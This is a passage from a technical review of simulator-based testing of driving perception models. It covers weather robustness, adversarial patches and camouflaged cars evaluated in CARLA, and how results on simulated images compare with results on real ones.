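The three models stay in the same order, but at night SegFormer-B5's lead over Mask2Former Swin-L grows from 1.8 points to 9.3. Sunset is now easier than rain for SegFormer-B5, so a few two-wheelers determine which of the two conditions is worse for it.

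A consistent prediction can also be wrong. Suppose SegFormer-B5 mistakes a white van for a building in the sunny image, with a confidence of 0.7. A model that also calls the van a building at night then scores higher than one that recognizes the van. The threshold of 0.6 removes some of these errors, but it also removes pixels where the reference model was unsure but correct. Those pixels are probably more common on distant objects and along outlines, so the test may leave out the parts of the scene where darkness reduces accuracy most.

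Comparing each model's predictions with its own sunny prediction would remove SegFormer-B5's advantage. SegFormer-B5's scores already come from such a comparison, and the other seven models' scores could be calculated the same way without new images. This would still measure only how stable the predictions are. With labels from a simulator, the tester could calculate every model's accuracy in every condition, including the sunny one.

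### Counting only what a model first got right

With correct labels, a tester can also combine stability and accuracy in one number. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, did this for rendered household objects. Their method puts questions of the form "Would your classification still be correct if the object were viewed from the top?" The score is the proportion of correct conserved predictions:

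C(θ) = (objects classified correctly both in the reference view and under change θ) / (objects classified correctly in the reference view).

If a model recognizes 90 of 100 objects in the reference view and still recognizes 45 of those when they are half hidden, its score is 0.50. A second model that recognizes 60 at first and 36 of those when they are half hidden scores 0.60. Ruiz and colleagues leave out objects a model never recognized to try to keep its general trouble with rendered images out of the comparison. However, the second model's 60 objects may be the easy ones, which are more likely to be recognized after a change. Scoring both models only on objects that both recognized at first would remove this advantage.

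The 272,000 images show 92 object models in a virtual kitchen, each under 27 kinds of lighting. One thing changes at a time. The object turns in steps of 15 degrees, the camera circles it or rises from table height to directly above, the object shrinks to a fifth of its size, or another object slides across in front of it. Ruiz and colleagues compared five pairs of networks, each with one ConvNeXt and one Swin. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring parts of an image step by step. Swin is a transformer, which calculates how strongly patches of the image should influence each other. The two networks in each pair are almost equal in size and in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

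They found three main differences:

- **Pose.** ConvNeXt was steadier on average when the object or camera turned, and all its versions were steadier in views from above. The largest ConvNeXt kept about 73% of its correct answers when looking straight down. There were exceptions, such as one of the smaller versions, whose score collapsed when the camera was low.
- **Scale.** ConvNeXt was much better with shrunken objects in three of the five pairs. In the other two, the networks were about equal, with Swin slightly ahead on the smallest objects.
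- **Occlusion.** Swin was slightly better, mainly when the other object hid the most. When the team deleted random patches from real ImageNet photographs, Swin again had the advantage, and it grew as more of the image disappeared.

The selection problem is probably small for the largest pair, because both networks ranked the true class among their five most likely answers for over 90% of the full-sized objects. Larger networks and those trained on more photographs were generally steadier under every kind of change.

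The evidence on light is indirect. When the camera circles an object, the object's pose and the light on it change together. ConvNeXt's lead was larger in this test than when the object turned under fixed light, so Ruiz and colleagues infer that ConvNeXt also handles changes in light better. But the background also changes when the camera circles. The dataset shows every object under all 27 kinds of lighting, so a tester could keep the object and camera still and compare the lightings directly.

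### Fog in measured steps

Virtual KITTI had one strength of fog, while *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) has three. It contains 666 CARLA scenes, each in four aligned versions, one clear and three with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. Visibility here means the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast. A car 40 metres away keeps about 48% of its contrast in the light fog, 30% in the moderate fog and 9% in the dense fog. *FogDrive* calculates the fog from CARLA's depth maps instead of using the simulator's own fog.

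They trained a YOLOv8 detector on the clear images and tested it on 7,188 frames at each strength. Then they trained a separate detector on each kind of fog. The scores are mAP@50 for vehicles.

| Fog | Trained on clear images | Trained on the same fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.692 | – |
| Light | 0.561 | 0.693 |
| Moderate | 0.459 | 0.716 |
| Dense | 0.272 | 0.647 |

The detector trained on clear images lost 19% of its score in light fog and 61% in dense fog. As in Virtual KITTI, its errors were mainly missed cars. In dense fog, its recall fell from 0.623 to 0.253 and its precision fell from 0.808 to 0.689.

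The second column helps explain the first. Fog can lower a score because it hides the cars or because the detector wasn't trained on fog. Dense fog lowered the score by 0.420, and training on fog recovered 0.375, so about nine tenths of the loss in this simulated fog came from unfamiliarity. The eight GTA models and the Virtual KITTI trackers were also trained mainly on photographs taken in good conditions, so their losses don't measure how much information bad weather removes.

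In moderate fog, the fog-trained detector beat the clear-weather score. Panwar and colleagues suggest that fog simplifies the picture by fading the background while the labelled cars, all within 100 metres, remain visible. The two detectors were trained separately and their scores differ by only 0.024, so the difference may also be due to chance.

They also used the exact pairs to test software that removes fog from an image before detection. After extra training on the pairs, one network produced images much closer to the clear originals than a simple method from 2009 did, and it was closer at every strength of fog. In dense fog, however, the simple method gave the better detection score, 0.438. How closely a cleaned image resembles the original is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work on it.

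FogDrive isolates the effect of fog but not of darkness, because the half of its scenes set at night are different from the daytime ones. It also has no labelled pedestrians.

### Several kinds of weather at once

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) varied cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's direction and height together in CARLA. Each setting takes three values, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations of weather and light. In every run, a car approaches a stop sign on the same road at 30 miles per hour. The sign is obstructed at one of four levels, which brings the total to 972 approaches. This grid shows how conditions combine, which a test that changes one setting at a time can't do.

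Five detectors trained on ordinary photographs were used to detect the sign. The car passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and remained at least that high. Fog and a low sun had the largest effect. For YOLOv8, the detector whose results the team shows in detail, confidence fell steadily as fog thickened, at every level of obstruction. Its results varied most when the fog was thickest and the sun was below the horizon.

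Two features of the test make bad weather look safer than it is. First, the stopping distance stays at its dry-road value in every approach. By Vassilev and colleagues' formula, a car with a reaction time of one second needs about 51 metres to stop on wet asphalt, so a sign recognized at 30 metres in the rain would count as a pass although the car could not stop in time. Second, they use the spread of confidence among the detectors as a sign of trouble. The standard deviation is 0.44 if three detectors report 0.9 and two report nothing, but it is zero if all five miss the sign, so low disagreement is reassuring only when the average confidence is high.

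### When the answer should change

In the tests described so far, the correct label is the same in every kind of weather. But the correct answer can change with the weather when a vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in words, is asked what the car should do. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) converts clear driving scenes into fog, rain or snow and counts how often a model revises its decision. Unlike reference consistency, this measure treats an unchanged answer as a failure. The models often kept the same answer even when visibility became much worse, and snow changed their answers less than rain or fog did.

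Neither rule works for every question. A car waiting at a red light should stay where it is in any weather, and a model that switches to speeding up in fog has changed its answer for the worse. A fair test therefore needs a correct answer for each image. In *Lumos* (2025), the program that creates the scene also supplies that answer. In one test, it places a barrier across the car's route in CARLA, in clear weather or rain, and stores the question of whether a building blocks the way, along with the right answer. The program picks object positions at random from ranges, such as 10 to 20 metres ahead, so the clear and rainy scenes form exact pairs only if the tester keeps those positions the same.

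If a model's answer stays the same when fog is added, there are at least two possible explanations. The fog may leave no trace in the model's internal activity, or it may leave a trace that doesn't affect the answer. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) takes CARLA images that differ in one respect and looks for that difference in the model's internal activity as well as its answer. The study covers whether an object is present, how many there are, where they are and which way they face, but not weather. With pairs of clear and foggy images, the same method could distinguish between these explanations.

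## How are adversarial objects tested in a simulator?

To test an adversarial object in a simulator, researchers change only a poster or the paint on one car and keep the rest of the scene, including the weather, fixed. The simulator also makes the test safe, whereas a misleading poster beside a real road could cause an accident.

### Pasted, colour-corrected or rendered

The easiest test needs no simulator. The experimenter replaces a rectangle of pixels in a stored photograph with the pattern and runs the model on the result. But a camera on the road never records a poster exactly as it looks in the file. The poster looks smaller from a distance and narrower from the side, it may be in shadow or glare, and the camera's lens and sensor add blur and noise.

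*Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of adding a patch to a street scene in the CARLA simulator. The first method pasted the patch onto the finished image, where it stayed bright although the pavement around it was in shadow. The second placed a plain green panel in the scene, measured how the light there changed the green, and changed the patch's colours in the same way before pasting it. This looked better but still left visible flaws. In the third, the simulator's engine drew the patch as the surface of the panel, so it got the same shadows and reflections as everything else in the scene.

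Much of an adversarial pattern can be lost simply because the camera is far away. A typical simulated billboard patch measures 3.7 by 7.4 metres and has 150 by 300 coloured squares, each about 2.5 cm wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, each square covers one image pixel at 25 metres. At 50 metres, each pixel covers four squares and blends their colours. A patch pasted directly onto an image keeps all its squares unless the experimenter shrinks it.

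Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, tested patches both pasted onto Cityscapes photographs and rendered on billboards in CARLA. On the photographs, patterns that made no allowance for changes in viewpoint or light lowered the mean IoU of the segmentation model BiSeNet to 0.39, compared with 0.63 for a random pattern of the same size. On the CARLA billboard where they worked best, BiSeNet scored 0.42 with such a pattern and 0.44 with a random one. For every other combination of model and billboard, the difference was 0.01 or less. The team made separate patterns for the photographs and for CARLA, so the two sets of results don't come from the same patterns. Still, a test on photographs alone would have made this kind of pattern look far more dangerous than it was on a simulated street.

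Pasting adversarial patches onto images, instead of rendering them in the simulator, has remained common. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) renders its patches in CARLA, but notes that the evaluation it builds on, from the American defence research agency DARPA, only pasted its patches.

### A harmless object of the same size

A patch can lower a model's score even if its pattern is harmless. It may hide part of a car, or the model may react to any large, colourful picture. The experimenter therefore needs three versions of each scene: one without the object (score M₀), one with a harmless object of the same size in the same place (M_h), and one with the adversarial object (M_a). The total change splits into two parts:

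M_a − M₀ = (M_h − M₀) + (M_a − M_h).

The first bracket is the effect of any object of that size, and the second is the effect of the pattern.

In the tests on photographs, BiSeNet had a mean IoU of 0.69 without a patch. It scored 0.54 with a random patch covering about 9% of the image, and 0.19 with an adversarial patch of the same size, designed to work despite changes in its position and size. The presence of a patch accounted for 0.15 of the 0.50 lost with the adversarial patch, so a test without the random patch would have overstated the effect of the adversarial pattern.

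The table gives the mean IoU for three billboards in CARLA. The adversarial posters were made for each specific location.

| Billboard and model | No poster | Random poster | Adversarial poster | Effect of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ICNet | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.03 |
| 1, BiSeNet | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| 1, DDRNet | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| 2, ICNet | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.03 |
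| 2, BiSeNet | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| 2, DDRNet | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.49 | −0.13 |
| 3, ICNet | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.59 | −0.04 |
| 3, BiSeNet | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 | −0.02 |
| 3, DDRNet | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |

The random poster matters less here because the billboard is in every version and hides the same things with or without a poster. The random poster still accounts for 0.02 of the 0.05 that ICNet lost at the first billboard. The pattern's effect averages about 0.06 and exceeds 0.10 in only two of the nine cases.

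A single random pattern is a weak control, because a model may react differently to noise than to a plain surface. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests gray, white and random-noise patches, though it pastes them onto images. For a billboard, an ordinary advertisement would also be a useful control, because the adversarial poster would replace one.

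### CARLA-GeAR

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *A Dataset Generator for a Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness*, introduced CARLA-GeAR, a tool that generates datasets for this kind of test. It covers segmentation, 2D object detection, 3D object detection from two cameras, and depth estimation from one camera. The published datasets include ten situations: six with one billboard, three with two billboards, and one with a patch on the back of a truck. The tool places the camera car at varying distances from the patch and adds random traffic.

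For each situation, *CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues) has test sets of 50 images with no patch, with a random patch and with a patch made for each network. According to the journal version, the sets share a seed and differ only in the patch. The tool reruns the scene for each set, so the checks for reruns described earlier also apply. Generating 50 images takes about eight minutes.

The next table shows the results averaged over the ten situations. The two depth models are scored by their error in metres, so an increase means worse performance.

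| Model | Task | Score without patch | Average change | Largest loss in one situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet | Segmentation (mean IoU, %) | 32.8 | −2.8 | −12.7 |
| BiSeNet | Segmentation (mean IoU, %) | 25.5 | −5.9 | −10.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection (mAP, %) | 20.5 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| RetinaNet | Detection (mAP, %) | 20.7 | −0.7 | −3.4 |
| AdaBins | Depth (error, m) | 14.7 | +6.5 | +13.7 |
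| GLPDepth | Depth (error, m) | 12.8 | +5.0 | +8.8 |
| Stereo R-CNN | 3D detection (AP, %) | 51.9 | −8.5 | −33.2 |

The depth models consistently performed worse. AdaBins's error grew by almost half on average, and by more at the double billboards (11.3 metres) than at the single ones (5.1 metres). The truck patch had almost no effect on any network except BiSeNet, which lost 4.5 points. Stereo R-CNN lost 33 points at one double billboard but gained nearly four at one of the single billboards. With only 50 images per set, changes of a few points may be due to chance.

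These changes are differences between results with the adversarial patch and results with no patch, although the datasets also include a random patch as a control. They therefore combine the effect of adding any patch with the effect of the adversarial pattern.

The small changes in mAP for the two flat-image detectors may also be misleading. Nesti and colleagues report that the patches always had a visible effect on the detectors' output, and they conclude that mAP is a poor measure of this effect. One possible reason is that false boxes do not lower average precision if the detector is less confident in them than in all its correct boxes. Counting the false boxes and missed objects near the billboard would be more informative.

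The scores without a patch are also low. BiSeNet reaches 69% on Cityscapes but only about 25% on CARLA images. The team attributes this gap to the difference between CARLA images and photographs, and to CARLA's very detailed labels. A model that already performs poorly may be easier to fool, or it may have fewer correct predictions for a patch to disrupt.

The image pairs can also be used to test defences. A patch detector gives each image a suspicion score, and researchers measure the detector's performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random patched image gets a higher score than a random clean one. For DDRNet, the Z-Mask detector had an AUROC of at least 0.98 at eight of the nine billboard sites and 0.68 at the other. For GLPDepth, its AUROC was 0.00 at two sites, meaning every clean image got a higher suspicion score than every patched one.

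Z-Mask can also cover the suspected patch. At one double billboard, this reduced AdaBins's extra error from 13.7 to 6.1 metres. At another site, it lowered Stereo R-CNN's score by 8.9 points on images with no patch, a loss that testing only on patched images would miss.

Liu and colleagues show that a small change in a test can make a defence fail. In one of their CARLA scenes, a person walks past a wall with an adversarial patch on it. A defence that removes the unchanging background erases the patch while the camera is still, but fails when the camera moves slightly. The researchers can repeat the walk by changing one line in their tool's configuration file, whereas on a real street they would have to stage it again.

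### Camouflaged cars

An adversarial pattern can also cover a whole car. *Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) introduces the DCI dataset to test whether detectors still find such a car. The paper compares three published camouflage patterns (FCA, ASA and DAS) with the original paint on the same car model, an Audi E-Tron. The main part of the dataset shows the car at more than 20,000 positions, from 40 angles and 15 distances. The table gives the percent average precision for cars in that part.

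| Car surface | YOLOv3 | YOLOv6 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 65.4 | 73.4 | 56.8 |
| FCA | 56.8 | 68.4 | 47.2 |
| ASA | 41.6 | 65.7 | 44.8 |
| DAS | 57.4 | 65.7 | 50.5 |

YOLOv3 lost an average of 13.4 points across the three patterns, Faster R-CNN lost 9.3 and YOLOv6 lost 6.8. (The abstract gives 6.59 for YOLOv6, which does not match the table.) ASA caused an average loss of 14.5 points, about twice as much as either of the other patterns, but most of that difference comes from YOLOv3. ASA and DAS were equally effective against YOLOv6.

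The original paint is an imperfect control, because repainting a car changes how well it stands out even if the new pattern isn't designed to fool the model. In one daytime scene at a junction, YOLOv3 scored 42.2 with the original paint but 58.7, 55.8 and 69.6 with the three camouflage patterns. The patterns made the car easier to find in this scene, perhaps because the original paint blended into the street. Adding a car with a random pattern would show how much of each change comes from the adversarial design and how much from the new colours.

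The DCI images are also a compromise between pasting and rendering. The longer article, *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), explains that CARLA draws the background, a second renderer draws the car, and the program combines the two with a mask. The second renderer receives the colour, strength and direction of CARLA's light. The article lists no setting for the shadow of a nearby building or for fog in front of the car.

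### Distance, angle and weather

Zhang and colleagues conclude that results for the same scene were similar in different weather. In the two scenes below, this holds for YOLOv3's scores with the original paint but not with the camouflage.

| Scene | Weather | Original paint | FCA | ASA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera standing still | Clear noon | 99.6 | 91.7 | 50.9 | 96.5 |
| | Clear night | 98.8 | 64.1 | 56.3 | 81.7 |
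| | Wet, cloudy sunset | 98.1 | 88.5 | 55.6 | 72.5 |
| Driving straight | Clear noon | 75.1 | 62.4 | 27.3 | 69.7 |
| | Clear night | 79.8 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 81.8 |
| | Wet, cloudy sunset | 75.3 | 69.3 | 52.9 | 70.8 |

When the car drove straight, ASA lowered the detector's score by 48 points at noon but only 3 at night. With the stationary camera, it lowered the score by 42 points at night. FCA was far more harmful at night than at noon with the stationary camera, but less harmful at night on the straight road. The results of testing each pattern in only one scene and one kind of weather would therefore depend heavily on which were chosen.

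CARLA-GeAR's billboard patches were less sensitive to weather, but CARLA-GeAR tested them in only five mild presets, from clear noon to soft rain. It excluded night, fog and heavy rain because the networks had not been trained on those conditions. This separates the effect of the patch from the effect of unfamiliar weather, but it doesn't show whether the patches work in the dark.

There are fewer numbers for distance and angle. DCI varies both widely, but its table combines all the angles and distances in one row. A billboard turned 60 degrees away from the camera appears half as wide, so it probably loses some of its effect. Real photographs also suggest this. Nesti and colleagues report that some patches in APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches, fail because they are bent or seen at an extreme angle.

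### When the model drives the car

Early work in CARLA measured crashes instead of labels. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on the simulated road to test two end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. One model had learned from human drivers and the other by trial and error. The team chose drives that each model completed with few mistakes, then repeated them with the lines.

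Some lines made the cars leave their lane or crash. Right turns were the most vulnerable, while driving straight was fairly safe. The model trained on human driving did better than the other. Many lines had little or no effect and so served as controls, showing that black paint alone did not cause the crashes. A follow-up, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019), also found lines that worked on straight roads and lines that sent the car along a different route. Both studies used CARLA 0.8.2 and the driving models that came with it, so their crash rates are weak evidence about current systems.

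Once the car reacts to the lines, the images no longer match, so only the outcomes of the drives can be compared. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which dresses simulated pedestrians in adversarial T-shirts, therefore separates two tests. The first checks whether the detector fails, regardless of what the car does. The second checks whether that failure causes a driving error. Both are necessary because a car may brake in time even if the detector misses a pedestrian in a few frames.

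### From the simulator to the street

To measure how much of a pattern's simulated effect carries over to a real road, researchers would have to print the pattern at the size used in the simulator and photograph it from the same distances, along with a harmless poster. They would then divide the pattern's effect on the road by its effect in the simulator, measuring both against the harmless poster. If the pattern lowers the score by 0.15 in the simulator and by 0.05 on the road, a third of the effect carries over.

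Nesti and colleagues tested an adversarial poster outdoors. It changed ICNet's output over a considerable area around it, while a random poster did not. Parts of the image far from the poster stayed correct, and the effect weakened with distance. They concluded that such attacks are much less effective in the real world. In *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023), a later study of digital and real-world patches, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues again found that the damage was often confined to the area around the patch.

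However, the outdoor test can't be used to measure how much of the attack's effect carries over from the simulator to the real world. The printed poster had a different pattern from the ones in CARLA and measured 1 by 2 metres instead of 3.75 by 7.5, about a fourteenth of the area. A poster 2 metres wide looks as large at 8 metres as one 7.5 metres wide does at 30. The team had also retrained ICNet on CARLA images for the simulated test but not for the outdoor one. The weaker effect outdoors may be due as much to the smaller poster as to the move to the real world.

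*RAUCA* (2024) tested car camouflage in CARLA under the 16 kinds of weather used to make the pattern and 16 new ones, including a dust storm. The team then printed its pattern and four earlier ones, stuck them on 1:12 model cars and photographed them with a phone at different times of day. This tests the patterns with real ink, light and a camera. But a model car photographed from one metre stands in for a full-size car at 12 metres, without the air, traffic and road surface in between. Success on a model car makes success on the road more plausible, but doesn't show how large the effect would be there.

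Tests in a simulator can overstate the danger of adversarial objects. A simulated poster is perfectly flat and clean, and its colours don't depend on a printer or fade in the sun. The patches in CARLA-GeAR are also close to a worst case, because the team that made them had full access to the network each patch was meant to fool.

The model tested in a simulator may differ from the one used on the road. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) retrained its two detectors on CARLA images before attacking them, because the original versions did poorly in the simulator. The retrained detectors may be easier or harder to fool than the originals.

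A rendered test can also miss a real danger. Glossy paint, a dirty lens or the way a sensor reads out an image may make a real object more deceptive than its simulated copy, and the engine reproduces such effects only as well as its programmers modelled them. A pattern made for photographs may also fail in CARLA because the model reacts differently to rendered streets. *AdvScene* (2026) addresses part of this problem by reconstructing real places from photographs, so the surroundings match a specific street, unlike those in CARLA's hand-built towns. It then tests a fixed patch there under different viewing conditions. But even if a patch has no effect in a simulator, an attack on the road may still succeed, because the test covers only certain patterns, materials and camera effects.

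## Do vision models behave the same on simulated and real images?

A poster that fools a model in CARLA may not fool it on a street because of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what a tester observes in simulation and what they would observe in the corresponding real situation. For still images, the gap can come from differences in surface appearance, scene contents, cameras or labels.

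Appearance means colour, texture and light. For example, simulated asphalt may repeat one clean texture where a real road has patches, oil stains and tyre marks. Scene content means which objects are present and their shapes. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) compare a camera recording with a similar simulation and mark several such differences, including a different model of car and different road markings. They add that a separate investigation is needed to find out whether these differences change how a system drives.

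Real cameras also add effects that simulated images can lack. For example, the rain in Virtual KITTI consists of falling particles, without the drops that gather on a real lens and bend the light.

Different labelling rules can create a gap in scores even when the model behaves identically on both images. KITTI's annotators drew boxes by hand, usually slightly larger than the car and with varying margins. Gaidon and colleagues calculated each virtual car's box by projecting a 3D box onto the image. Suppose a detector has learned the annotators' habits and draws the same 104 by 54 pixel box on both images, matching the annotator's box exactly. Its IoU on the photograph is 1.00. If the projected box on the clone measures 112 by 56 pixels and encloses the detector's box, the IoU there is 5,616 / 6,272 = 0.90.

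### False confidence and false alarms

The gap can mislead a tester in two ways, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence and false alarms. False confidence arises when the simulation is easier than reality and hides a failure that occurs on the road. A false alarm is a failure that occurs only in simulation, so engineers may spend time searching the model for a fault that is in the simulator.

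In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) produced both real and simulated images by driving a small car around a marked indoor track with obstacles and rebuilding the car and track in Unity. They tested two driving systems. One is a neural network, trained on real images, that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The other finds obstacles with a laser depth sensor and plans a path around them.

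The experiments included real drives and three other kinds of test. The software-only tests simulated everything. In the second kind, a real car moved around the room but the driving system received simulated sensor data. In the mixed-reality tests, the real sensors recorded the room and software blended virtual objects into the recordings. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track.

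| Driving system and course | Real | Software only | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, same course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

In simulation, the camera network failed on a course that it could drive in reality, which is a false alarm. It also passed in simulation in an unfamiliar room where the real car left the track every time, which is false confidence. Because the errors went in opposite directions, a tester could not correct the results by adding a fixed safety margin.

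The camera network's false alarm persisted with a real car and simulated images but disappeared with real images and virtual objects, which suggests that the images caused it. For the depth-sensor system, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the planner the true obstacle positions. The system then completed all eight runs in reality and all eight in software, so its failures in reality had come from perception. The simulated depth data had been too clean to cause those failures.

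These samples are small. If the depth-sensor system failed at the same rate in simulation and in reality, a split at least as uneven as four of eight against none of eight would still occur about 8% of the time. A small car in a room is also a much simpler case than street traffic, though it let the team repeat the dangerous runs physically.

### Real videos and their clones

The most direct way to test the gap in perception is to run one model on both a real video and its clone. Gaidon and colleagues did this with the five KITTI videos behind Virtual KITTI, using the same detector and trackers as in their weather tests. The table gives each tracker's MOTA in percent.

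| Video | DP-MCF: real | Clone | MDP: real | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded city street | 73.9 | 73.1 | 81.8 | 82.8 |
| Road to a busy junction | 72.5 | 74.0 | 80.7 | 81.1 |
| Junction, stationary camera | 88.3 | 88.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Forest road | 93.0 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 90.9 |
| Motorway | 81.0 | 82.0 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Average | 81.7 | 82.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 |

The averages differ by at most half a point, and no single video differs by more than 1.5 points. The videos are also in almost the same order for the clones.

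Other measures differ more between the real videos and their clones. On the crowded street, DP-MCF's recall fell from 85.5% on the real video to 79.5% on the clone, while its precision rose from 93.1% to 98.4%. The tracker missed more cars in the clone but reported fewer false ones, so the two changes nearly cancelled out in MOTA. Across all five videos, DP-MCF followed 73.9% of real cars for at least four fifths of their time on screen, but 63.9% of cloned ones. Its correct boxes overlapped the true boxes by 85.7% on the real videos and 78.9% on the clones.

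Gaidon and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the labels. KITTI's annotators did not consistently count cars that were almost completely hidden, whereas the clones used a fixed threshold, which the team set separately for each video to match KITTI's labels as closely as possible. Labels plausibly explain the differences for cars at the edge of the picture or behind other cars. They may not fully explain the result for the forest road, where the overlap fell from 87.2% to 73.0%, because a cloned car with a slightly different shape would also lower the overlap.

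### Settings chosen to agree

The close match in MOTA also depends on how the team chose the trackers' settings, such as how confident the detector must be before a tracker uses a box. For each real video and its clone, they searched for one group of settings to use on both. The search used Bayesian optimization, which picks each new trial in light of the earlier results. Let r be the MOTA on the real video and v the MOTA on the clone. The search maximized

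r + v − |r − v|,

after scaling this quantity by how much the other tracking measures differed. The expression equals twice the smaller of the two scores, so the search gained nothing by raising one score above the other.

Suppose one group of tracker settings gives 90% on the real video and 70% on the clone, and another gives 80% and 79%. The first scores 90 + 70 − 20 = 140 and the second 80 + 79 − 1 = 158, so the search selects the second and the reported gap is one point. An engineer who tuned the tracker on real videos alone would choose the first and find a gap of 20 points.

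Cabon and colleagues repeated the comparison for Virtual KITTI 2 with a newer detector, and the average scores again agreed to within 0.3 points. They conclude that, for every pair, some settings give the tracker a high and similar MOTA in both worlds. This is weaker than claiming that a tracker with given settings will behave the same in both.

The tracker was tuned separately for the old and the new clones, so the results also show how much the settings matter. On the same real video of the crowded street, the tracker scored 86.3% with the first group of settings and 89.9% with the second. That 3.6-point difference is several times larger than any difference between a real video and its clone. On the real forest video, the share of cars that the tracker followed most of the time was 47.1% with one group of settings and 88.2% with the other.

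The clone comparison still provides some evidence of transfer. Whatever the settings, the tracker could have scored high on the clones only if a detector trained on photographs could recognize the rendered cars. To measure the gap in scores between real videos and their clones, a tester could choose the settings on other real videos, then keep them fixed while running the tracker on each real video and its clone.

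### Models without tuned settings

Cabon and colleagues came closer to such a test with GANet and SfmLearner, the two depth networks from their weather tests. They downloaded both networks already trained and ran them without a search. Averaging their scores for the five real videos gives GANet an error of 1.52 pixels, compared with an average of 1.11 over the new clones. The difference of 0.41 pixels is larger than the 0.33 pixels that simulated heavy rain added to the error on the clones.

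On a second measure, error rate, GANet averaged 0.161 on the real videos and 0.160 on the clones, but these averages hide differences that cancelled out. On the motorway, the error rate was 0.223 on the real video and 0.143 on the clone, while on the forest road it was 0.234 on the real video and 0.283 on the clone. Cabon and colleagues conclude that the clones perform similarly to the real videos, which holds for the average error rate but not for each scene.

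SfmLearner gave the most uneven results. The table shows its average error on the two videos for which the team reports depth.

| Video | Real | Old clone | New clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded city street | 4.13 | 4.40 | 4.18 |
| Road to a busy junction | 2.90 | 5.10 | 6.95 |

The new rendering almost closed the gap on the first video but widened it on the second, where the network's error on the new clone was more than twice its error on the real video. More realistic rendering therefore does not guarantee results closer to those on real video for every model and scene. Some of the difference may also come from the reference distances, which are exact for the clone but have to be measured for the real video.

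A test on paired images can survive some of these differences because it measures a change in score. Let R be a model's score on real images and S its score on simulated ones. The error in the simulated effect of fog is

(S_fog − S_clear) − (R_fog − R_clear) = (S_fog − R_fog) − (S_clear − R_clear).

If the model scores ten points lower on every rendered image, clear or foggy, than on the matching real one, the difference cancels when the foggy score is subtracted from the clear score, and the simulator still gives the correct effect of fog. Comparing a clear real image with its simulated clone measures the difference only in clear weather. Neither a perfect match nor a mismatch in that comparison shows whether simulated fog has the right effect.

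### Same output, different evidence

A model can also give the same answer on a real and a simulated image for different reasons. It might steer by the lane markings in the real image but by the edges of buildings in the simulated one. The steering angles could match in clear weather, but fog that hid the buildings and not the lane markings would change the model's steering only in the simulator.

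Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tried to measure such differences. Their method finds the smallest change to an image that would noticeably change the model's output, and treats the altered pixels as the decisive evidence. First they reduce the output to one number, s, which is the steering value or, for a segmentation model, the average probability of the class in question. Then they set a target that differs from the model's own output by 0.1 and search for an altered image x′ that minimizes

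(s(x′) − s_target)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′).

The first term pulls the output towards the target. The second keeps x′ close to the original image x. The third, total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. The weights w and λ determine how much the last two terms count.

The search takes 80 steps for the steering model and 60 for the segmentation models. Among the steps that moved the output by at least 0.08, the team keeps the one that changed the image least. If no step moved it that far, they keep the step with the largest effect. The evidence map shows how much each pixel changed, averaged over the three colour channels. If the search altered the lane markings but not the sky, the map is bright on the markings and dark in the sky.

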